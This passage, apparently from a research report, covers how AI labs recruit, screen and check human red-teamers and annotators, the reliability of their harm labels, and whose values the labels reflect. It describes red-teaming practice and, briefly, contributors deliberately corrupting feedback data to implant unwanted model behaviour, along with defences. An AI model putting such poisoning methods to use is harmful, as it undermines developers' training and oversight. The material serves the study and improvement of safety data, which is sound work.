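The test measured agreement with the researchers. People can agree with one another while all differing from the researchers, so the result doesn't mean that the test made the team worse. OpenAI had also chosen the team partly for its range of sensitivities, which might lead its members to disagree more often. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that screened workers will give more consistent labels. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the screening made little visible difference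 to that overall preference. But most of the prompts were everyday requests, and the unscreened group might have done worse on dangerous ones.

### Anthropic's checks on writing

Anthropic let crowd workers start before screening them, then reviewed their conversations with the assistant. Bai and colleagues checked the workers' writing because it was easier to assess than the accuracy of their choices between two answers. They suspected that workers who wrote well and led the assistant into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its replies.

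The researchers reviewed the work of the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, rather than reading everyone's. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well joined a group of "select" workers, which eventually had around 30 members, and the team contacted them daily through a shared Slack channel. The researchers banned a small number of people for very poor data, and vetted Upwork freelancers in a similarly light way.

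The team deliberately did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth about as much as a smaller, more strictly checked one. When the team later measured agreement on about 320 comparisons, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random between two replies. The team suspected that this sample was unusually difficult. The figure still gives little support to the idea that good writers make good judges, although a proper test would compare the select workers with the rest.

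Filtering workers by agreement score might have hurt red-teaming by removing some of the people who were exploring the hardest cases. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower scores, because choosing between the replies was harder.

Checking the most prolific workers first is efficient because a few hours of reading covers most of the data. However, a worker has to produce a lot before anyone notices the quality. Someone who contributed ten excellent attacks and left would not have made the list, and pay per task gave everyone else a reason to produce quickly.

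The most serious weakness is that the closest vetting covered few of the red-teamers. Anthropic sent its high-priority tasks to the select workers. It sent red-team tasks mainly to a second group, drawn from the general population of Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification, on a less regular schedule. Anthropic also gave advice on more advanced ways of testing the assistant, including ideas for finding new tricks, through the select workers' Slack channel, so the group doing most of the red-teaming did not receive it.

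### Tutorials and comprehension checks for Sparrow

DeepMind put more effort into teaching. Before starting on real data, each participant completed five to ten practice tasks that the researchers had written by hand. After each task, the participant saw the correct answer and an explanation of why an expert would choose it. This kind of tutorial can teach people who would have failed an entry test, which matters when almost everyone is new to the task.

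The researchers then used comprehension checks, which were examples whose answer should be clear to anyone who had understood the task. Glaese and colleagues used a rater's data only if the rater passed at least 75% of these checks. OpenAI's cut-off for agreement was also 75%, but the two percentages measure different things. Comprehension checks identify raters who are confused or not paying attention. They can't distinguish a decent judge of difficult cases from an excellent one, because both should get the obvious cases right.

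The 75% requirement applied to people who rated conversations against the rules or chose between replies. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule only had to answer some simple questions about the instructions. DeepMind therefore screened these participants less strictly than the raters, even though they also judged their own attempts and a wrong judgment from either group could distort the training.

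The entry conditions also narrowed the range of attacks. People who share a country and a first language are likely to know much of the same slang and many of the same stereotypes, and few will think to test a chatbot in another language. Anthropic's restriction to workers in the United States had the same drawback. Such restrictions make it easier to write instructions and set pay, so a laboratory may reasonably accept them for a first experiment. But a model with users worldwide needs attackers from more places.

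### Meta's four tests

A year later, Meta described a longer selection process, with four tests, for the people who produced data for its *Llama 2* chat models. The first test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and two writing tasks. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. The third had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates had to match the Meta team's preferences on at least 27 (87%). In the last, candidates wrote replies to several prompts, which staff assessed by hand.

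These pass marks look stricter than OpenAI's, but the comparison is rough because the two companies used different questions. Using several tests in a row also saves staff time, because a laboratory can reject weak candidates with a language test before anyone reads their written answers.

It is unclear how many of the people who compared answers or attacked the models took these tests. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, links the tests to supervised fine-tuning. It found no statement that they also applied to the people who supplied preference data, no figures for the number of annotators or their backgrounds, and nothing further on the subject in Meta's later publications. Two of the tests included ranking answers, so they would have suited preference work, but that is not evidence that Meta used them for it.

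### Why none of the screens found good attackers

The three procedures from 2022 screened for sound judgement, good writing and an understanding of the task, all of which help a red-teamer. None of them tested how well candidates could attack a model.

Anthropic's own data suggests that such a measurement would have been useful. Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how effective each worker was at getting the assistant to give responses that scored low on harmlessness. Some workers were particularly effective and others were not, although the same recruiting process had admitted them all. Accounting for these differences did not change the main comparisons between models.

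A laboratory could test for this ability with a short paid trial. Each candidate would attack the same model for a fixed time, and independent judges would decide which attacks had worked. Four sets of five conversations would have cost between $30 and $38 per candidate at Anthropic's rates for Mechanical Turk, plus the cost of judging. The laboratory could also add the attacks to its training data.

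A trial of twenty attacks would identify very weak and very strong candidates but few others. If typical candidates succeed in 35% of attacks, the rate Anthropic's workers reported, almost all of them will score between 3 and 11 out of 20, varying by luck alone. Someone with a true success rate of 50% would average 10, which is within that range. To distinguish the two reliably, a laboratory would need a longer trial or a continuing record of each worker's results after hiring.

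A simple count of successes would also favour people who find one trick and repeat it. The trial would have to reward variety, for example by counting variations of an attack only once. Using a model that resists the best-known tactics would make the trial more informative, since candidates would have to devise their own.

Laboratories can also separate the job of attacking the model from the job of judging the results, as Xu and colleagues did when they had other people verify the attackers' labels. A laboratory can then hire people who are good at only one of these jobs. This costs more per conversation and exposes additional people to harmful text that they did not write.

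Some topics require specialist knowledge that general screening tests do not assess. Ganguli and colleagues received attacks about explosives and illegal drugs, but could not tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous answer. A layperson may mistake a fluent but useless recipe for a successful attack. Laboratories usually address this by bringing in domain experts, who need a different kind of vetting.

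### Data vendors in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, much of the recruiting had moved to specialised data vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. OpenAI had already found some of its InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI, but the numbers had since grown greatly. Mercor reportedly hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, more than 90 times the size of Anthropic's whole red team in 2022. The 30,000 figure covers all kinds of training data, so it does not show how many contractors did red-teaming.

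Anthropic's team read the work of its 20 most prolific workers, but a few researchers cannot do the same for 30,000 people, so vendors have automated part of the selection. An AI system may interview applicants and assess their answers, which lets a vendor interview thousands of people in the same way and at any hour. These interviews are best suited to checking whether people can talk knowledgeably about their field. They test red-teaming less directly than a trial attack does, because describing a good approach is easier than making one work.

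Some vendors also run background checks, which can verify applicants' identities and parts of their history but don't show how well they will do the work. These checks are a sensible precaution when contractors will see unreleased models or collect methods for defeating safeguards.

Time-tracking software helps clients check that contractors paid by the hour worked the hours they billed. It records when a contractor is working, and some programs also record screen activity. This monitoring suits red-teaming poorly, because a contractor who spends ten minutes thinking about why the last attack failed may appear idle, while one who sends many near-identical prompts appears busy. A vendor that uses activity records to decide which contractors to keep risks rewarding quantity again, which hourly pay was supposed to prevent.

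Vendors might not tell contractors which laboratory they are working for. This protects the client's plans but makes red-teaming harder. A contractor who doesn't know who the developer is can't consult its published policies to decide whether a borderline reply breaks them, and can't easily report a serious weakness except through the vendor. Contractors must also decide whether to do unpleasant work without knowing whose product it will improve. In 2022, Anthropic asked its red-teamers to keep the project confidential too, but it told them that their data would serve research on making AI models less harmful and that it might publish their conversations without their names.

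Vendors sometimes advertise the small share of applicants they accept. These figures are company claims, and even an accurate one is weak evidence of quality. A vendor that hires 1,000 of 10,000 applicants accepts 10%. If it advertises more widely and receives 100,000 applications, it can hire the same 1,000 people and report 1%. A laboratory would learn more from the contractors' results on a trial it designed itself.

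### Impostors, shared accounts and help from chatbots

These checks work only if the person who passes them also does the work. On a remote platform, a qualified applicant can pass the interview and then sell or lend the account to someone else. Several people can also take turns using one account. In either case, the vendor's records would still show a verified contractor with good test results.

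A single identity check at the start can't detect later account sharing. Repeating the check at unpredictable times and comparing later work with the trial sample both make sharing harder. A laboratory can also mix items with known answers, like DeepMind's comprehension checks, into the normal work and notice when an account's results suddenly fall. Each method will raise some false alarms because people travel, change computers and have bad days. Automatically banning accounts after one unusual result would therefore remove some honest workers.

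Shared accounts distort adversarial data as well as pay records. Laboratories use worker identifiers to see whether many attacks come from the same person, as Ganguli and colleagues did. If ten people share one account, the laboratory will underestimate the variety of its red team and can no longer estimate how effective each person is. Someone who controls ten accounts can also make a single favourite tactic look like ten independent discoveries.

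Chatbots have made written tests that applicants take at home much weaker evidence of ability than they were in 2022, whatever the pass mark. The screening tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind date from before the release of ChatGPT, when a tactful reply to a sensitive prompt was good evidence that the candidate could write one. An applicant can now ask a chatbot for the reply, and for a plausible ranking of several answers with reasons.

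Contractors can also have a chatbot write their attacks after they are hired. A laboratory that pays people to attack its model is partly paying for ideas that a language model would not produce. If the attacks come from a chatbot, the laboratory pays human rates for automated red teaming, and it may wrongly conclude that its model has withstood attacks from a varied group of people. Some use of AI tools can be legitimate, as with Redwood Research's rewriting tool, because the researchers knew which passages came from it and could compare the results with and without it. Researchers can't make that comparison when contractors hide their use of a chatbot.

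## How can a laboratory tell good adversarial data from bad?

Even after screening the people it hires, a laboratory has to check what they send in. In many kinds of crowd work, it can compare an answer with a known correct one or see how many workers gave the same answer. Neither check works on attacks. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) points out that most quality checks assume a limited set of possible answers, only one of which is right. Two red-teamers with the same instructions will almost never write the same attack, and both attacks may be good.

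A successful attack can be of little use if the laboratory already has many like it. The laboratory therefore has to judge whether the attack is labeled correctly and whether it adds anything to the rest of the data.

### Successful attacks that add little

Suppose one worker submits 100 attacks built on a single template, and 90 succeed. Another submits 20, of which 5 succeed, each by exploiting a different weakness. The first worker has the higher attack success rate, 90% compared with 25%, but has found only one weakness.

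Most of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected came from about 15% of the workers. These 50 or so people averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The researchers estimated how effective each worker was, but someone who reused one reliable template could still score well, so these estimates would not show which workers were repeating themselves.

People who build or reuse red-team datasets worry about repetition too. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 12 people who had created a dataset and 10 who had reused one. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged the results mainly by attack success rate, coverage (how much of the space the prompts reach) and diversity. One interviewee complained that BeaverTails, a public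 dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly repeats the same actions in different words. Another said much the same about AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions.

One interviewee judged a dataset to be representative because it had examples in every category of an existing list of harms. This test is weak because it cannot reveal harms that the list leaves out. Most of the interviewees were academics and only three worked in industry, so large laboratories may judge their data differently.

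The easiest remedy is to remove duplicates. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then drops one of any two texts whose embeddings are too close. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this for a dataset about AI agents that leak private information, with a cut-off of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Its scenarios are ordinary tasks, not attacks, but the same check works on attacks.

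A cut-off that high removes only near-copies. A lower one would catch more template attacks, but it might also treat two attacks as duplicates because they share a topic, even if they use different tactics. Chai and colleagues note that different embedding methods pick up different aspects of a text's meaning, so the choice of method affects which attacks count as duplicates. Duplicates do the most damage when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set.

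A laboratory can also limit how much of the data comes from one topic or one person. Tamber and colleagues capped each subject area at 25% of their scenarios because the language models that wrote them kept producing scenarios about health. A limit on each worker would have changed Anthropic's dataset much more. If each of the 50 most prolific workers had stopped at 200 attacks, the total would have fallen from about 39,000 to about 18,000, and those workers would still have supplied more than half of it. Less strictly, a laboratory can accept every attack but train on only a sample of those from the most prolific workers. It then pays for data it doesn't use, but it doesn't turn away skilled attackers, and workers have less reason to open a second account.

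At the other extreme, the 3,516 annotations in PrivacyAlign came from 599 people, or about six each. No one person's habits can dominate such a dataset, but every newcomer needs instructions and practice, and six annotations are too few to tell whether someone annotates well.

Paying extra for new kinds of failure addresses the problem more directly, but somebody has to decide what counts as new, and workers will dispute the decision. Updating the model that people attack avoids some of these disputes. In Dinan and colleagues' game, for example, a trick that the newest classifier had learned to catch no longer earned points. Each update takes staff time and computing, and it makes old tricks less profitable only if the training on them worked.

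### How often people agree that an attack worked

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. This can look impressive when the labels mean little. If two people each call 90% of attacks failures without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

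If two people agree on 75% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

Ganguli and colleagues measured kappa on the same 1,000 attacks that their reviewers sorted by topic. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, as the attacker had done. The researchers then counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and lower ratings as failure.

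| People compared | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

The researchers called this "poor to fair agreement". The five-point figure somewhat understates agreement because they used Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two raters), which treats a 3 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 against a 4. The yes-or-no figure is still low. If about 35% of the ratings in the sample were "yes", which was the attackers' own success rate across the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agreed on about 77% of attacks.

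Agreement rose slightly when the attackers' ratings were excluded. Attackers know what they were trying to get, so they may rate a reply that seems mild to others as a success, or a harmful reply as a failure because it wasn't the one they wanted. Anthropic also asked attackers more detailed questions about how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear pattern in the answers and did not report them.

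Some of the disagreement comes from cases where it is unclear what counts as success. Interviewees told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about models that first refused and then answered anyway, replies that were only partly harmful, and attacks that worked once and then failed. They also found it hard to classify inaccurate bomb-making instructions, because the model had complied with a dangerous request but nobody could use the result. Similarly, in a cluster of 916 attacks in Anthropic's data, workers asked for personal information, and some of the addresses the model supplied were invented.

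Two reviewers could agree on every fact about such a conversation and still label it differently. A written rule, such as "count the attack as successful if the model tries to help, even if its answer is wrong", would settle many of these cases, but not disagreements that reflect different values.

Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's screened InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The tasks were too different to rank the groups by these rates, and neither group was judging whether an attack had worked.

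Agreement also understates how often each person is right. If two people judge independently and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 63% implies that each is right about 75% of the time, and 72.6% implies about 84%. This assumes that each item has a right answer and that people make unrelated mistakes, and neither assumption is safe for judgements of harm. Still, the calculation shows that labels with modest agreement can carry a good deal of information.

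Kappa can also be misleading, especially when one label is rare. PrivacyAlign's annotators marked whether each reply leaked private information and whether it left out something the task needed.

| Label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks private information | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Omits needed information | 75.8% | 0.120 |

The raw agreement figures are close, but only 16.5% of replies received the "omits" label. Two people who assigned that label at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, which leaves little room to do better than chance. The same problem will arise when people attack a well-defended model and few attempts succeed. A laboratory should therefore look at raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa.

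### Checking the labels

Known-answer items, like DeepMind's comprehension checks, are the usual first check. If one item in 20 is a check, about 5% of payments buy no new data. Staff also have to keep writing new checks because workers may recognise or share old ones.

This method is no use for a person who judges only replies to their own messages, since nobody knows the answer in advance. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, tackle the problem for ordinary chatbot users who choose between two replies. They take one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then estimate how attentive each user is from how often the user prefers the stronger one:

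share of choices for the stronger model = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

Here m is the share of the time a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (fully attentive). If m is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, a is 0.5. Estimating a takes a lot of data, because even after 100 choices the standard error of the user's share is about 5 percentage points, a quarter of the 20-point gap between random choice and full attention in this example.

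A laboratory could adapt this for red teaming by pairing a safer model with a less safe one and checking how often the attacker marks the less safe model's reply as more harmful. But an attacker who found a weakness specific to the safer model would look careless, so it would be a mistake to discard that person's data without reading it.

Repeated labels need no such assumptions about models. If three people judge an item independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time:

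0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Five people would raise this to about 84%. Three labels cost three times as much as one, but a laboratory can save money by asking for a third only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority decision, and if people are right 70% of the time, it takes an average of 2.42 labels per item. Tamber and colleagues similarly collected at least two annotations for each training item and three for each test item, and asked for more when no clear majority emerged.

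Voting makes labels less accurate when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose a fluent but useless recipe for a dangerous chemical fools most non-chemists, so each rater has only a 40% chance of judging it correctly. The majority of three will be right only 35% of the time, and adding more raters of the same kind won't fix this.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on numbers alone. The study recruited 165 Americans through an online platform to label texts from earlier research. The recruits disagreed with one another more on ambiguous texts. But they matched the original human coders less well than language models did, even on tasks where those coders agreed closely with one another. The tasks did not involve red teaming, but the results suggest that extra labels from a crowd may not converge on a careful reader's judgement.

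When someone other than the attacker judges the result, the attacker's own bias is removed, but Anthropic's reviewers covered less than 3% of the attacks. A laboratory therefore has to decide which attacks to review first.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model's mistakes to help choose which comparisons to check. People verified a small set of comparisons under strict rules, and the researchers tested a reward model on them. Software then searched a large unverified pool for comparisons like those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. It fetched up to eight for each clear mistake, but only one for a correct answer given with 90% confidence. A group of language models labelled these, guided by similar examples that people had verified. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the process continued without people, and the researchers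 eventually trained on 26 million of 40 million comparisons.

In this later stage, the system accepted existing labels without rechecking them when the reward model predicted them with high confidence. This saves a lot of work but is risky for adversarial data. If the reward model already scores a certain kind of harmful reply too highly, and a worker has mistakenly labelled such a reply as the better one, the two errors match and the system accepts the label. Checking a random sample of the accepted comparisons would show whether this happens often.

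### Written reasons and model judges

When there is no correct answer to check against, a laboratory can ask people to explain their choices. In PrivacyAlign, annotators labelled two replies, chose the better one and wrote why. A language model scored how specific each explanation was and flagged the poor ones. The researchers manually reviewed annotators with many flags, and when they confirmed that someone's work was bad, they removed everything that person had submitted. They also removed clearly rushed work.

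The model is used only to select the annotators whose work people should read. A sound judgement can come with a terse explanation, so removing annotators automatically would favour those who write at length. However, the method takes up annotators' time. After small trials, the researchers set a minimum length for explanations and reduced the number of items in each assignment.

After submitting a judgement, annotators also saw an AI-written comparison of the replies, so that they could catch oversights and revise their answers. The comparison listed which details each reply contained but included no judgement on whether it was right to share them. Showing it first would have saved more effort, but it might have influenced the annotators' initial judgements.

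Many makers of red-team datasets use a model to judge whether an attack worked. One interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had helped run a competition with more than two million chats, too many for people to read. Another found that a popular model judge could give the same prompt different scores on different occasions, and used three automatic evaluators to compensate. If those scores fall on different sides of the cut-off, the measured success rate changes even though the attack and the target model have not. A third interviewee complained that researchers rarely test a judge on their own task before trusting it.

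Most of the interviewees still trusted people more than models, but only eight of the 22 reported any human checking. Most had no particular criteria for choosing checkers. Some used students or colleagues, and one used Mechanical Turk but worried that anonymous workers might rush. A claim that humans validated a dataset is therefore weak evidence of quality unless it includes who they were and how often they agreed.

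### Text that workers generate with AI

Written explanations and attacks are useful only if the worker wrote them. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a summarisation task. Chatbots were new then, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed. They flagged participants as suspicious if they copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, even though all of the Mechanical Turk participants had approval ratings above 98% from earlier work. About 41% of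 the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

The groups were small, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. A five-minute opinion survey is also very different from red teaming. But the gap between the platforms is too large to attribute to chance, and Anthropic recruited most of its red-teamers through Mechanical Turk in 2022. A laboratory that recruited the same way today could not assume that people had written the attacks.

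*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This figure doesn't measure how many answers were AI-written, and researchers who were worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond.

Among those 44 researchers, the most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Xu and Malkin's data casts doubt on speed as a sign, because their suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference could be due to chance. Style was more useful, but two people who read the answers missed 11 participants whom the recorded behaviour or their own admission had flagged, and suspected 6 others whom it had not.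 Only five of the 44 researchers had used automatic detectors, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that no detector is yet reliable enough.

Style is probably an even worse guide in red teaming, where people deliberately imitate official documents, play characters and write in strange ways. Pasting is also less suspicious, since an attacker may paste a long document or rework an earlier attempt. A record of typing over many sessions is better evidence than any single message, but collecting it requires watching people closely while they work.

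A comprehension question may help a laboratory catch careless workers, even when it can't prove that they used a chatbot. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered one such question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although leading chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin think that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. When the researchers asked Prolific participants not to use it, they detected no use, but with 50 people in each group, a fall from 8% to zero could easily be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

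AI-written text is a problem partly because it is less varied than what people write. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers mentioned more themes but were noticeably more alike than the other answers. A collection of attacks that were this similar would contain fewer unusual ideas.

Banning chatbots completely may not be the best policy. Liu and colleagues let annotators consult search engines and chatbots but required them to make the judgements themselves. A red-teaming project could do the same and ask people to mark which text came from a model, as long as disclosure never reduces their pay. When a laboratory only suspects undisclosed use, it can leave the data out of training and still pay the worker, since the warning signs are too unreliable to justify an accusation.

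### Contributors who intend to do harm

Research has shown that deliberately corrupted feedback can implant unwanted behaviour in a model. Checks for carelessness offer limited protection, because a person who wants to corrupt the data has an incentive to pass them. Filters for harmful text don't help, because honest red-teamers also write a lot of it.

The best defence is to prevent any one person from controlling both an attack and its label. If the laboratory assigns each conversation at random to reviewers who don't know the attacker, they have no reason to support a false label. Limiting each worker's share of the data reduces the damage one account can do, and identity checks make it harder to get around the limit with several accounts. A laboratory can also hold back a newcomer's data until it has reviewed a sizeable sample.

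Some corrupted data will still get through, so the laboratory needs to be able to find and remove it later. It should record who supplied and labelled every item. It can then train two small models, one with a suspicious batch and one without, and compare how they behave on a test set written only by trusted staff. This takes computing time and may miss a change that affects only rare requests, but it is fairer than treating unusual labels as proof of bad intent. If the laboratory finds a problem, the records let it remove everything from that contributor and retrain.

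## Whose judgement of harm does the model learn?

Even a red team of honest and careful workers passes on its own view of what is harmful. Of the 324 people who attacked Anthropic's models, 115 completed a demographic survey for Ganguli and colleagues. Ninety-four of them (82%) were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none was aged 18 to 24. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not link anyone's background to their attacks. It is also unclear how many of the roughly 50 workers who made most of the attacks answered it, so the demographics of the people who shaped the data could differ a good deal from these figures.

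The workers' backgrounds matter because the researchers chose not to define "harmful", which they considered too complex and subjective. It makes little difference who judges whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, since anyone can check the answer, but nobody can look up whether a joke about a religion is harmful. If nobody on a red team recognises a particular slur, the data will probably contain no attacks that use it and no labels that count it as harm.

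### Three roles for an annotator

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear why an annotator's judgement should count. He distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every reply. The right label is the one the developers would have given, so the developers can overrule any annotator they disagree with.

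In the evidence role, annotators tell developers something the developers don't already know, so ignoring their labels discards information. That information may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive.

In the authority role, annotators help decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because they represent the public. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have this authority. A random or representative sample of the population might have it if the developer agrees to accept the group's decisions.

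| Role | Whom to recruit | What a dissenting label is | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | An error | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually an error, unless the dissenter knows more | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Part of the result | Keep the percentage on each side |
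| Authority | A random, representative sample | A legitimate vote | A fair voting rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

Coyne treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened contractors for agreement with them. He treats Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic as a case of evidence, because they let workers interpret "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. The evidence category fits the red-team data only loosely. The survey suggests that the workers were a poor sample for measuring public opinion, and the researchers had not checked whether the workers knew enough to provide evidence of facts about harm.

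Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting labels. A laboratory that recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff ends up with its staff's opinions. Coyne also warns that a company could keep control but claim the public had decided, and so appear less responsible for the harm its model does.

He recommends choosing a role for each kind of judgement. Developers can decide on a chatbot's tone, knowledgeable people can check medical doses, and a community can report what offends it. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election, he favours giving the public authority. This would require separate data for each kind of judgement, and somebody would still have to decide which takes priority when they conflict. Anthropic's red-team task combined all these kinds of judgement in a single choice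 between two replies.

### One answer, four verdicts

Suppose an attacker gets a chatbot to say that members of an ethnic group are naturally gifted at mathematics. A hundred raters decide whether this breaks a rule against stereotypes. Twenty of them belong to the group, and 14 of those say it does. Of the other 80, only 24 agree, so 38 of the 100 raters say the statement breaks the rule.

If the raters stand in for the developers, the correct label depends on what the developers think. If the developers object even to flattering stereotypes, the 62 raters who accepted the reply were wrong. If the labels are evidence of whether the reply hurts the people it describes, the 20 raters who belong to that group are probably the best judges, and 70% of them say the reply breaks the rule. If the labels are evidence of public opinion, about 38% of the public would say it breaks the rule, provided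 that the raters resemble the public. If the raters have the authority to decide, the reply is acceptable by 62 votes to 38, unless their voting rule gives minorities special protection.

The choice affects training. A rule model like Sparrow's, trained on the majority verdict, would learn that such replies have a near-zero probability of breaking the rule. Trained on the votes of all the raters, it would learn a probability of about 0.38, and trained on the votes of the group itself, about 0.7. Reinforcement learning would then hardly discourage the stereotype in the first case, but would discourage it mildly in the second and strongly in the third.

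Many laboratories collect only one label per item, so they never take a vote. Training then pushes the predicted probability towards the share of the whole pool that would object. If the group made up 3% of the pool and not 20%, that share would be

0.97 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.31

The model would learn to treat the stereotype as less harmful, even though nobody had changed their mind or decided to give the group less weight.

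### Do different groups judge harm differently?

Flattering stereotypes divided raters in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 people for it, aiming for an even spread across gender and ethnic groups. Of these, 225 attacked a chatbot, producing 8,360 conversations. A program generated each attacker's instructions, which named a rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

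The raters usually belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also gave some conversations to outsiders. Members of the group thought the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's combined rate for outsiders on both rules is 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither is consistent with 41% on each rule, so the separate figures are safer to use.

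Members of the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while people outside the group seemed to object more often when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had said. Much of the disagreement was unrelated to group membership. For example, raters disagreed about whether a stereotype in a fictional story broke the rule.

The researchers also had members of the targeted group carry out half of the attacks on it. They found no significant difference between the success rates of members and outsiders. The study therefore gives a laboratory more reason to recruit judges from the targeted group than to recruit attackers from it. However, success rates can't show whether members thought of different attacks from outsiders.

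In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans, rather than the usual three to five raters, rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters in each of three age groups. Each rater answered 16 safety questions, and a single "yes" made the rater's verdict "unsafe".

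Even with this strict rule, the crowd was more lenient than the in-house safety experts who labelled the same conversations. The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. A laboratory that wanted its raters to apply its experts' judgement would conclude that the crowd was wrong about a third of the time. One that wanted to know what the public thinks might conclude that its experts were too cautious, but it would need a different sample to be sure, because a pool with equal numbers from each ethnic group does not match the American population.

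Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited more widely. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. The researchers asked them to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects, although this was not red-teaming. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region did. If red-teamers also choose subjects that are prominent where they live, a team from one country will hardly test some subjects.

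The researchers then simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. In the American sample, all-male panels tended to choose models that the population as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative panels. All-white panels did better than representative panels for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white, so a laboratory that looked only at average ratings would have preferred the all-white panels.

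### What if the same person gives two different answers?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings often don't express opinions, although the discussion above assumes they do. People answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. To test whether an opinion is stable, the researchers propose that a laboratory ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about related cases.

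They applied the first two tests to existing data from PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They looked for very similar items that the same person had rated and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
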